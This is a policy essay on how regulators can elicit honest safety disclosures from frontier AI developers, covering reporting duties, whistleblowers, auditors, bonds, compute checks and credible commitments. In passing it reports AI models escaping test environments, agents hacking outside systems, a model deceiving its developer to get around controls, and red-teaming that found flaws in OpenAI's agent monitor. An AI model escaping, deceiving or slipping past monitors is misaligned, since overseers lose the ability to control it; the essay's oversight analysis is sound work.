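The EPA gives no discount for a repeat violation, which it defines as one similar to others at the facility within the past several years. For AI, a similar cause matters more than a similar result. If a developer reports two escapes from test environments with unrelated causes, it may just be good at finding problems. If both happened because the developer left the same internet connection open, it should be penalized for the second.

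The policy also requires a company to come forward before a regulator would probably have discovered the problem through its own investigation or a tip. In the example above, this requirement removes the profit from waiting. A developer that confesses after a journalist asks for comment should get credit for cooperating, but not for reporting.

The EPA's exclusion for serious harm is the hardest to transfer to AI. It covers violations that caused serious harm or may have put the public in imminent and substantial danger. Nearly every important fault in an advanced AI model might endanger someone, so the same wording could exclude the reports a regulator most wants. A better rule would exclude deliberate and reckless conduct, but let a developer keep the discount if it took reasonable care and reported a serious near miss.

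If people have already been hurt, the public may not accept a reduced penalty for developers who report their own problems. The regulator can then rely on a legal duty to report, and penalize concealment in addition to the fault itself.

### Reporting duties for AI incidents

AI laws already require companies to report problems. The EU AI Act requires companies with the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and the code of practice adds deadlines. California and New York have their own rules.

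| Rules | Deadline for a first report |
|---|---|
| **EU code of practice** | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| **California's SB 53** | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| **New York's RAISE Act** | 72 hours |

A duty to report makes hiding an incident a breach in itself. But these reporting deadlines start only when the developer knows about the incident, so they never start for a company that doesn't search its test records. Developers therefore also need a duty to search. A regulator could require them to check a set share of their records each month for signs that a model had left its test environment, and to keep proof of these checks.

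The duties also leave out many near misses. Most incidents that developers must report under SB 53 involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The statute also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only outside a test designed to provoke this, and only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that breaks into another company's systems without hurting anyone might not qualify. Regulators therefore still need developers to volunteer information that the law does not require.

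None of these rules sets a fixed discount for reporting. Until the Commission decides what to do about the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed, other developers can only guess how it will treat companies that report. A regulator could publish a schedule of penalties. If a company made an honest mistake, found it through its own search and reported it on time, the regulator would take back any gain but impose no fine. If the company reported late but nobody else had found the fault, it would pay part of the normal fine. If the company hid the fault, the fine would be high enough to offset the chance that the regulator would never find it.

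Voluntary schemes need evaluation from the start. American aviation has had a safety reporting programme since 1975, but Toffel and Short quote a 2004 finding by Congress's auditors that the agencies running it had no formal national programme to measure whether it worked.

### What insiders can reveal

Employees are the other main source of information about hidden faults. The AI Office has an online channel where people can report breaches anonymously and answer follow-up questions. Since August 2026, EU whistleblower law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, though it probably offers little practical help to an engineer whose employer is in San Francisco.

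California's SB 53 protects employees who report problems if their job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. They may go to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the company has broken the statute, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and tell the employee each month what they are doing about the report. The RAISE Act has no comparable section, so employees in New York depend on the state's general labour law.

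In the example with two fines, suppose protecting whistleblowers raises the chance officials find a fault the company knows about from 40 to 70 percent. Hiding the fault then costs €35 million on average instead of €20 million. But if the regulator gives no discount for reporting, the same protection makes it riskier for a company to investigate faults it may be unable to fix. Whistleblower protection and a discount therefore work best together.

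Several safety staff left AI companies in autumn 2026, and their departures show the value and limits of what officials can learn from people who quit. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. *AISN #81* (2026), the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, reports that he warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

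These statements got public attention, but a regulator cannot fine a company for a broken culture. It can investigate a specific claim, and someone who had written safety reports might know which results the company left out, who decided to omit them and where the earlier drafts are. Officials could then request those drafts by name, and such a request is much harder for a company to evade than a general one for documents.

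Insiders are less able to settle how dangerous the technology is. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate of more than a 10 percent risk of extinction within a decade but considered current models low-risk. People with similar access can disagree about whether a company is behaving responsibly because they have different expectations about what will happen next. Most employees also see only part of one company, so they can't reliably compare it with its competitors.

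Employees who leave a company can speak more easily, but they lose access to new information. On 8 October 2026, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. If many people followed this advice, the companies would lose some of the employees most likely to notice and report a hidden fault. But those who stay may have shares and friendships that discourage them from reporting. A resignation can also alert officials to a problem after years of quiet objections have failed to do so.

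A regulator could offer every departing member of a safety team a confidential interview and ask each the same few questions, such as whether the company had left a serious result out of a report or whether anyone had told them not to write something down. If interviews were routine, accepting one would not mark anyone as a whistleblower. An employee with a grievance may exaggerate, so officials should check the answers against records before acting.

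### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Outside auditors can look for faults that a company missed and check its reports. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed the requirement before passing the bill. The EU's code of practice calls for independent outside evaluators to assess the most capable models. It makes exceptions for a model similar to one already shown to be safe and for companies that cannot find a qualified evaluator. The developer can choose and pay the evaluators itself.

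An experiment in Gujarat suggests that having companies hire and pay their own auditors could make the audits worthless. Since 1996, the Indian state has required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions. The auditors needed certification, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row and could lose their licence for false reports. Even so, plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while doing one properly at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

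For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to change the audit rules for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. They randomly assigned auditors to these plants and paid them 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges made surprise visits to repeat 20 percent of the readings. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these checks, with the most accurate half earning 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earning 35,000.

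Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate air pollution. Repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. The auditors had reported readings just below the limit for 73 percent of plants, low enough to look legal but not so low as to look suspicious.

The new rules made auditors about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met a pollution limit. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement did not come just from hiring better people. Pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants reduced it most. Extra random inspections had achieved much less in the same state.

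The researchers made all the changes at once, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depended on one another. For example, if a plant can still choose its auditor, an auditor known for leniency will keep getting work no matter what the surprise checks find. The regulator's penalties probably mattered too. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten.

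AI regulators could copy most of this. Developers would pay a levy into a fund, and an independent body would assign auditors and pay them a fixed fee from it. The fee would have to cover enough staff and computing power for serious tests. Assigning auditors at random is harder when only a few organisations are qualified, and some of those may depend on developers for contracts or access to models. The body could exclude auditors with such ties to the developer being audited and choose at random among the rest.

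Surprise checks would also need adjusting. A second laboratory can measure the same chimney ten days later, but a developer may have changed its model by then. Auditors should keep the exact version they tested, along with the instructions and settings they used, so another team can repeat a fifth of the work.

Paying for accuracy is also difficult when experts disagree about the right answer. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical solution, in which whoever hires an inspector secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. An AI regulator could have engineers plant a known fault in a copy of a model, such as a hidden tendency to help with hacking, and give that copy to the auditor. An auditor that repeatedly missed such faults would get no more assignments, even if developers liked its reports.

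## What a developer can promise that a suspicious regulator can believe

An auditor can check what a developer has already done, but a regulator also has to decide how far to rely on the developer's promises. A developer might promise to finish certain tests before releasing a model, or to tell officials about a dangerous ability before anyone else finds it. A company can publish the same promise whether or not it means to keep it, so officials learn more from what the company would lose by breaking the promise than from the wording.

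### What makes a promise credible

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can gain by limiting their own choices. In one of his examples, a kidnapper would like to free his victim but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim promises not to, and may mean it, but once free he would have no reason to keep quiet. Schelling's solution is for the victim to confess to the kidnapper something he could be blackmailed for. Schelling also pointed out that companies benefit from their legal "right" to be sued, because nobody would lend money to a company that courts couldn't force to repay.

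Another economist, Oliver Williamson, wrote in 1983 about hostages, meaning anything valuable that one side loses if it breaks a promise. A good hostage matters a lot to the side that gives it and little to the side that holds it. In Williamson's example, a king who loves two daughters equally and must send one to a rival court should send the plainer one, because the rival will be less tempted to keep her.

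A promise can also be a costly signal, one that an insincere company would be unlikely to send, like the risky gestures in Kydd's model. Paying consultants to write a long safety report is a poor signal because honest and dishonest companies pay the same fee. Letting an inspector read internal messages is a better one because it takes an honest company some staff time but could ruin a company that is hiding something.

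These ideas suggest four questions to ask about any promise:

- Can outsiders see a breach?
- Who can punish it?
- What does a breach cost?
- Can the developer rewrite the promise?

The first three questions depend on each other, since even a large penalty deters little if outsiders seldom notice a breach or nobody punishes it. The fourth can make the others irrelevant, because a company that can change its promise the day before it would have broken it leaves no breach to notice or punish.

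The table gives rough answers for promises that AI developers have made or could make, from the weakest to the strongest.

| Promise | Can outsiders see a breach? | Who can punish it? | What does a breach cost? | Can the developer rewrite it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **White House pledges** | Seldom | No dedicated authority | Reputation | Yes |
| **Voluntary safety framework** | Sometimes | Customers and staff | Reputation | Yes |
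| **Framework under SB 53** | Sometimes | California's attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation | Yes, if it publishes its reasons |
| **Access for outside evaluators** | Yes, for what they may examine | Evaluators, by publicising it | Reputation | Yes, when the agreement ends |
| **Bond** | Only with good inspection | A neutral panel | The deposit | No |
| **Checks on computing use** | Yes, for large training runs | Governments | Access to chips | No |

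### Pledges to the White House

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced that seven AI companies had made eight voluntary commitments, including testing models before release and protecting unreleased model weights from theft. Nine more companies joined later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies against a detailed rubric, using each company's public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent. The average was 52 percent overall and only 17 percent for protecting model weights.

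A company could get a low score because it did little or because it disclosed little. Companies have some reason not to describe their security in detail, since the details would help thieves. But without them, a company with excellent security can look the same from outside as one with almost none, so neither the public nor a rival can tell who kept the promise.

Six companies signed a second set of pledges, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an independent outsider to check it again, and report the results to an independent committee of its board. The accord improves on the 2023 pledges by specifying who should look for a breach. It still creates no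 legal duty, and President Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it but called it only "a start". On the same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee like the one in the accord might have heard those warnings, but only if staff could reach it without going through those executives.

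### Safety frameworks and their revisions

A safety framework is usually more specific than a pledge, so outsiders have a better chance of spotting a breach. But the developer writes the framework and can change it. Anthropic published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and lists versions 3.2, 3.3 and 3.4 as taking effect on 29 April, 26 May and 8 July 2026. It publishes a marked-up copy with each version, so anyone can see what changed. Frequent changes are not necessarily bad, but a regulator has to read them all to know what the company currently promises.

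Two earlier changes did loosen the policy. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its next class of models so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders trying to steal the weights. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4 under that standard. In version 3.0 of the policy, in February 2026, Anthropic dropped its central promise to stop training more capable models if its safeguards were not ready. The company reasoned that stopping would do little good while competitors carried on.

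Anthropic now also sets itself dated safety goals, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps the original wording of those the company has completed or substantially changed. In February 2026, for example, the company set a goal of building, by January 2027, an internal method for finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons safeguards. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in its "bug bounty", which pays outsiders for finding such flaws. Anthropic declared the goal complete in October. Because the original wording is still public, outsiders can compare it with what the company says it achieved, although Anthropic itself judged whether it had met the goal.

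In November 2026 Anthropic went further than its framework required by pausing the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). Amodei explained the decision and proposed principles for legislation in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic had sold shares to the public less than two weeks earlier, so giving up sales was a costly signal.

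Outsiders lack the facts to judge how much the pause on general release costs Anthropic. It would cost little if the company had no new model ready, or if it could earn nearly as much by selling to selected customers. The company could also go on using a new model internally, and it can end the pause whenever it likes. A regulator that wanted to rely on the pause could ask what the company has ready to release, who is using it inside the company, and what would have to happen before the pause ends.

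### When the law holds a company to its framework

Under SB 53, California can penalise a large developer that breaks its own framework, but the developer can still change the framework. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This makes it harder to weaken commitments quietly, but the developer can make the change even if nobody finds the justification convincing.

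The duty could also make frameworks vaguer. A developer that promises to "test every model for 200 hours" can break the law by testing for 190, so it has a reason to promise "appropriate testing" instead, which is hard to violate. With penalties so low, lawyers may worry more about bad publicity from a lawsuit than about the fine. Officials can discourage vagueness by publishing the frameworks side by side and asking each company why it left out a detail that its competitors included.

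Developers can also try to change the law. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (October 2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz discussed a leaked federal bill that Anthropic had drafted. He judged it stronger in some ways than a rival bill and weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. A state regulator should discount a legal promise somewhat if the company is lobbying to abolish the law behind it, even if the company sincerely prefers one national law to many state ones.

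### Letting outsiders in

From 21 July to 11 August 2026, OpenAI let two outside researchers examine how it monitored its own AI agents. One came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the other from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes the terms. The researchers could read the company's internal code and documents and the instructions given to the monitor, which is itself an AI model. They also interviewed about a dozen staff, then gave OpenAI a 61-page internal report.

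OpenAI kept some control. According to *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026), the researchers had an escort on site and worked on OpenAI's devices, which could not leave the premises. OpenAI also redacted details of at least one flaw before publication in October, which was reasonable where the details would have helped someone defeat the monitor. The researchers found several flaws, and OpenAI told them it had patched every one affecting its production safeguards, but neither METR nor Redwood has evaluated that claim.

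OpenAI's decision to let the researchers in was a good signal, since a company that knew its monitoring was a sham would have had much to fear from their visit. Its statement about the repairs is an ordinary promise, which a second visit could test with little effort. A regulator should ask for that second visit in the original agreement, because a company may be less willing to invite the researchers back after bad publicity.

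METR has worked at Anthropic on similar terms. METR (2026) reported in March that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking a subset of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. He found new weaknesses, some of which the company had patched. None of the weaknesses severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's published risk report on its Opus 4.6 model. This kind of test is particularly useful to a regulator because it checks a developer's published statements.

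Redactions limited a later review much more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, but they can't check the reasoning.

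A regulator could solve much of this problem by receiving the full report in confidence. The developer would keep its secrets from competitors, and officials could judge whether the public summary was fair. Anthropic promises more lasting access in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measures such as how the company divides its computing power. The promise would be more credible if Anthropic needed an outside body's consent to remove an evaluator, because evaluators who want to stay would otherwise have a reason to soften their criticism.

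### Putting money at risk

A developer could also back a specific promise with a bond. It would deposit, say, €500 million with a bank and lose some or all of it if a neutral panel found that it had broken the promise. Since 1977, US federal law has similarly required coal companies to post a bond before they start surface mining, and they get it back in stages as they restore the land.

A bond can separate careful companies from careless ones. Suppose a careful developer has a 2 percent chance of losing the deposit in a year, through an accident or a mistaken ruling, and a developer that plans to cheat has a 30 percent chance. The average cost is €10 million for the careful one and €150 million for the cheat. If officials offer faster reviews worth €50 million a year to any company that posts a bond, the careful developer will accept and the cheat will not. (This ignores the cost of tying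 up the money, which both would pay.)

A bond has to be backed by more than the developer's own finances. American regulators let some large coal companies guarantee the restoration of mined land on their finances alone, and several of those companies went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016. Williamson's point about hostages also applies, because a regulator that kept forfeited bonds in its budget would have a reason to find breaches. The money should therefore go to victims or to independent safety research.

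Insurance is another option, because an insurer that expects to pay for accidents has its own reason to inspect. American nuclear operators must carry insurance, and if an accident costs more than the reactor's policy covers, the owners of all the other reactors must contribute, so each owner has a reason to care about the others' safety. AI developers could set up a similar pool, though insurers have little experience on which to base premiums. Insurance can also make a company more careless unless the company pays part of every loss. Neither a bond nor an insurance policy could cover the worst catastrophes, so both suit promises about testing, reporting and security better than a general promise not to cause harm.

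### Checking computing use

A developer might promise not to start a very large training run without telling the government. Such a run needs thousands of specialised chips in large data centres, which are hard to hide. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes how officials could check:

1. Developers notify the government before each large run.
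2. The largest data centres send auditors detailed, anonymised reports of how much computing they do.
3. Auditors send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not reply in time may be working on an undeclared run.
4. Inspectors visit to see whether anyone has tampered with the chips, and compare what they find with the usage reports.

The auditors would learn whether a chip was busy but not what it was computing, which should reassure developers worried about their trade secrets. A small sample could be enough. If a company were secretly using 5 percent of its chips, and all of those chips failed their challenges, testing 100 randomly chosen chips would catch at least one of them more than 99 percent of the time. The method would miss chips that officials didn't know existed, so Belfield also discusses keeping a register of advanced chips.

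Belfield suggests that governments let a company accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if it submits to oversight. A developer that then resisted oversight would risk losing its access to chips, which would hurt it far more than a fine.

These checks work best if more capable models need more computing power. Belfield assumed this in 2024 and conceded that his proposals would be much less compelling if better algorithms weakened the link. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gives evidence that the link is weaker. It reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, stayed below SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations. Officials who watched only for runs above that threshold could miss some of the world's most capable models. Computing checks can confirm that a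 developer delayed a run, but not that it used the time to make the model safer.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Even a sincere developer may be unable to make a believable promise on its own. Suppose a company has four rivals and would prefer that everyone slow down, an outcome it values at 10. It values racing while all four rivals slow down at 8, racing while at least one rival also races at 4, and slowing down while any rival races at 0.

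If p is the chance that all four rivals will hold back, holding back is worth 10p to the company and racing is worth 8p + 4(1 − p). Holding back is better only if p is above two-thirds. If the company is 90 percent sure of each rival, and their decisions are independent, it can be only about 66 percent sure of all four, which is just below two-thirds. It will therefore race, and a regulator that understands its position won't believe a promise to hold back.

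Some developers have dealt with this by making their promises conditional. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind also wrote in 2025 that its adoption of its protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

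With such clauses, a company is honest about what it will do under pressure, and a promise it can keep is more useful than one it can't. But one careless developer can release all the others from their promises. If each of five companies independently had a 5 percent chance of dropping a safeguard in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so is about 23 percent, and the other four could then follow. A company might also drop a safeguard because it misread a rival or chose to believe a convenient rumour about one.

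A regulator can make these clauses safer by asking for three changes. A neutral body should confirm that the rival has dropped the safeguard before another company relaxes its own. That company should relax only that safeguard, and only for a fixed period. It should tell officials beforehand, so that they can try to get the rival to restore the safeguard.

Officials can also help developers make a joint commitment. Each developer could sign a commitment that takes effect only when all the others have signed, so none is bound before its rivals. A government would probably need to approve the arrangement, since competition authorities might otherwise treat an agreement to hold back products as a cartel.

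### A common limit on capability

On 22 November 2026, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki suggested that developers could use perplexity to set common limits on how capable their models may become (Pachocki, 2026). Developers would pass each limit only after reaching an agreed milestone in understanding and monitoring what AI does. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. A model that always gives the correct next piece of text a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and better models have lower scores.

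Pachocki also published OpenAI's own scores, although he acknowledged that "it gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". Twelve days later Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate on shared measures. One developer took a small risk and another reciprocated, which is how cooperation starts under tit-for-tat. But a developer gives up much less by publishing a graph than by holding back a model, so the exchange is little evidence of whether either company would keep to a limit.

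Kaplan called perplexity an excellent research tool but objected to using it alone as a limit. He said it misses much of what makes models capable, companies could easily game it, and it would push them toward more reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that perplexity does not measure. OpenAI's own scores support the first objection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that they differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. A perplexity limit set just beyond GPT-4 could therefore have allowed most of the progress OpenAI made in those years.

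Mowshowitz also points out that scores from different companies are hard to compare, partly because their models divide text into different pieces. Suppose one model uses pieces of four characters on average and has a perplexity of 8, while another uses pieces of three characters and has a perplexity of 5. The first is slightly better at predicting the same text, despite its worse perplexity, because it needs 3 bits of information per piece, or 0.75 per character, while the second needs about 2.32 bits per piece, or 0.77 per character.

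An outside body could fix this by scoring every model per character on the same secret text. To address Kaplan's objections, it could also test the finished model, for example on how well it does AI research or finds security flaws, and apply the limit as soon as any one measure reached it. Measuring whether a developer understands its models well enough to continue is harder, and companies that want to continue should not be the only judges.

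Getting every leading developer to agree would also be difficult, as The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* argued after Sam Altman described to OpenAI's staff three proposals the industry had discussed. But the public exchange of figures has given regulators an opening to ask the remaining developers for the same data and offer to run the common test.

### Telling revision from retreat

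Developers can reasonably object to making promises they can never change, because nobody knows yet which safeguards work best and a company may bind itself to the wrong one. Suppose a developer promises to run a particular test before every release, and two years later all its models pass easily. Keeping the promise would then take engineers' time that they could spend on a better test.

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, share Wills's worry that specific rules soon go out of date, though such rules are easier to enforce. The chapter recommends starting mainly with broad principles, closely overseeing how developers apply them, and adding more specific rules as knowledge improves. It also recommends making some requirements more specific than others. This advice assumes that regulators develop the capacity to oversee companies, because a vague duty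 commits a developer to little if no one checks compliance.

A developer can promise a specific result without promising to use a specific method. For example, it could commit to having an outside team confirm, before each release, that the model gives no significant help to someone building a biological weapon. The developer could still change its filters, training methods and tests, as long as the outside team continued to decide whether they work.

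When a company changes a promise, officials should look at when it made the change, what evidence it had and what replaced the old safeguard. If it replaced an outdated test with a harder one months before its next launch, it is probably acting on something it learned. But a company that drops a requirement just before a model would have failed it is probably backing away from its commitment, even if it followed every step of its own amendment procedure and published a marked-up copy.

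A simple rule would make a promise harder to weaken while still allowing the company to change it. Changes that tighten a safeguard could take effect at once, but changes that loosen one would take effect after 60 days and would not apply to any model the company had already begun testing. If a safeguard turned out to be harmful, an outside reviewer could approve an immediate change.

Under this rule, Anthropic would have needed a reviewer's agreement to apply its narrower security standard to Claude Opus 4 eight days later. The change may have been justified, because defending against skilled insiders is very difficult and the company may have judged other threats more urgent. A reviewer could have tested that explanation while the answer could still affect the release.

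## What a regulator can promise that a suspicious developer can believe

Developers fear that officials will use their disclosures against them. Officials can ease this fear by limiting their own power to do so, but a regulator's promise, like a developer's, is credible only if others would notice a breach and whoever broke the promise would face serious consequences.

### Limits that officials can accept

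The table lists six promises that a regulator could make and compares them with European and Californian law.

| Promise | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| **Published enforcement policy** | Procedural rules and a maximum fine, but no schedule of penalties | A maximum penalty only |
| **Limits on using volunteered information** | No fixed protection | None |
| **Confidentiality** | Officials must protect trade secrets and source code | Incident reports are exempt from public-records requests |
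| **Equal treatment of rivals** | A general principle of EU law | No specific rule |
| **Reasons for each decision** | Officials must give reasons, and send preliminary findings before a fine | The attorney general must prove the case in court |
| **Appeal** | The Court of Justice can cancel or change a fine | A court decides every penalty |

Both laws protect a developer much more after officials have decided to punish it than while it is still deciding whether to report a fault nobody else has noticed. New York's Department of Financial Services could strengthen that earlier protection when it writes rules under the RAISE Act.

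A promise not to use a volunteered report as evidence is weaker than it sounds, because officials can still use the report to find other evidence. Suppose they have a 20 percent chance of discovering a fault by themselves, and the fine is €50 million. A company that stays silent expects to pay €10 million. If it reports the fault, officials might have a 60 percent chance of proving it with other evidence, which raises the expected fine to €30 million. Reporting would make the company €20 million worse off on average, even if officials kept their promise. To leave it no worse off, they would also have to cut the fine for a reported fault to about €16.7 million.

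Confidentiality has a similar gap. California lets officials send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. A regulator could promise to tell the company before sharing a report, and to share it only with agencies that accept the same limits.

### Many agencies and changing governments

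An agency can make promises only for itself and has little control over what other authorities do. If five authorities might each learn of a disclosure, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of using it against the company, the chance that at least one will do so is 41 percent.

Elections also make a regulator's promises harder to believe. Liu writes that the Trump administration rescinded its predecessors' executive orders on AI oversight and turned the AI Safety Institute into a centre focused on standards and security, because it wanted American companies to innovate faster than their foreign competitors. In June 2026 the same administration introduced its voluntary review of new models, which it kept short to avoid slowing innovation. A developer planning around federal policy would have had to change its plans at least twice in a year and a half, and a president can cancel the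 current order with a signature.

Federal and state governments also disagree about who should make the rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. The administration argued that 50 sets of rules would burden companies and slow them down. Supporters of state laws reply that Congress has not passed a law to replace them. California's SB 53 partly addresses this disagreement because it lets the state's Office of Emergency Services accept a federal reporting rule in place of the state's own if the federal rule is equivalent or stricter.

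### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces American consumer-protection law and had no special role in AI safety. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the agency confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed both companies in an investigation that began that summer. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that each demand is 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October, the same day the company was pitching its shares to investors.

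The FTC has said little about its reasons for investigating Anthropic beyond its power to investigate unfair or deceptive practices, including misleading users. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. It had warned investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi thought the FTC's focus on the company appeared to confirm that warning. But the investigation is weak evidence that the FTC singled Anthropic out, because the agency had also subpoenaed OpenAI, demanded testimony from people at other AI companies and said that more organisations would receive demands.

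The investigation came amid scrutiny of previously undisclosed security incidents (Walker, 2026, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*). A lawyer advising another developer could easily suspect that the companies' own disclosures prompted it, though nobody has shown that they did. Deception law gives developers another reason to keep their safety promises vague, because the FTC can compare detailed promises with a company's internal documents.

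### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The clearest case of an agency penalising a developer over its terms of use is the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, whose customer it was. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic had loosened its terms for national-security work but still prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted contracts to allow any lawful use. On 24 February 2026 he gave the company three days to agree, and it refused. On 3 March he declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days.

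The Pentagon said it could not let a private company dictate how it used its tools in a national-security emergency, according to S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon*. Anthropic argued that the government was violating its right to free speech by retaliating against it for opposing the two uses.

Courts have disagreed about who was right. In March Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked the designation and President Trump's order that all federal agencies stop using Anthropic's technology. Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026) quotes her as writing that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude". Breaking Defense's *Judge grants Anthropic preliminary injunction but Pentagon CTO says ban still stands* (2026) quotes her view that the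 official reasons seemed "pretextual". Lin also found that Anthropic had received no notice or chance to respond, and that the Pentagon had skipped safeguards required by Congress, such as considering milder measures (*Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*).

Lin ruled against the government again in August. But on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The majority held that the Pentagon had enough evidence that Claude could be unreliable in military operations because of its restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute. The dissenting judge wrote that a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was not a supply chain risk under the law. Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider, arguing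 that companies could face punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case.

A military buyer has good reason to avoid a product that might refuse an order, and it can buy from someone else. Other developers have more reason to worry about penalties beyond losing the contract. A government could reassure them by promising in law that a company in a contract dispute can lose only the contract, unless an independent body finds a separate security threat.

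Anthropic's dealings with Washington that week show that one part of a government can promise little on behalf of the rest. The company signed the White House safety accord four days after the appeals court's ruling, and the FTC's investigation became public the next day.

### Two bargains that use private regulators

A promise of goodwill is easy to withdraw, so some proposals offer developers a legal benefit in exchange for oversight. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that developers could apply for certification that they meet a heightened standard of care, issued by private bodies that the government authorises and oversees. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits for compensation (tort liability) when customers misused their models.

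Cybersecurity law provides a precedent. Liu notes that Ohio, Utah and several other states give organisations a defence against lawsuits over data breaches if their security programmes follow accepted standards. A company can rely on such a statute more safely than on an official's assurance, because a court will apply the statute even after the official has left.

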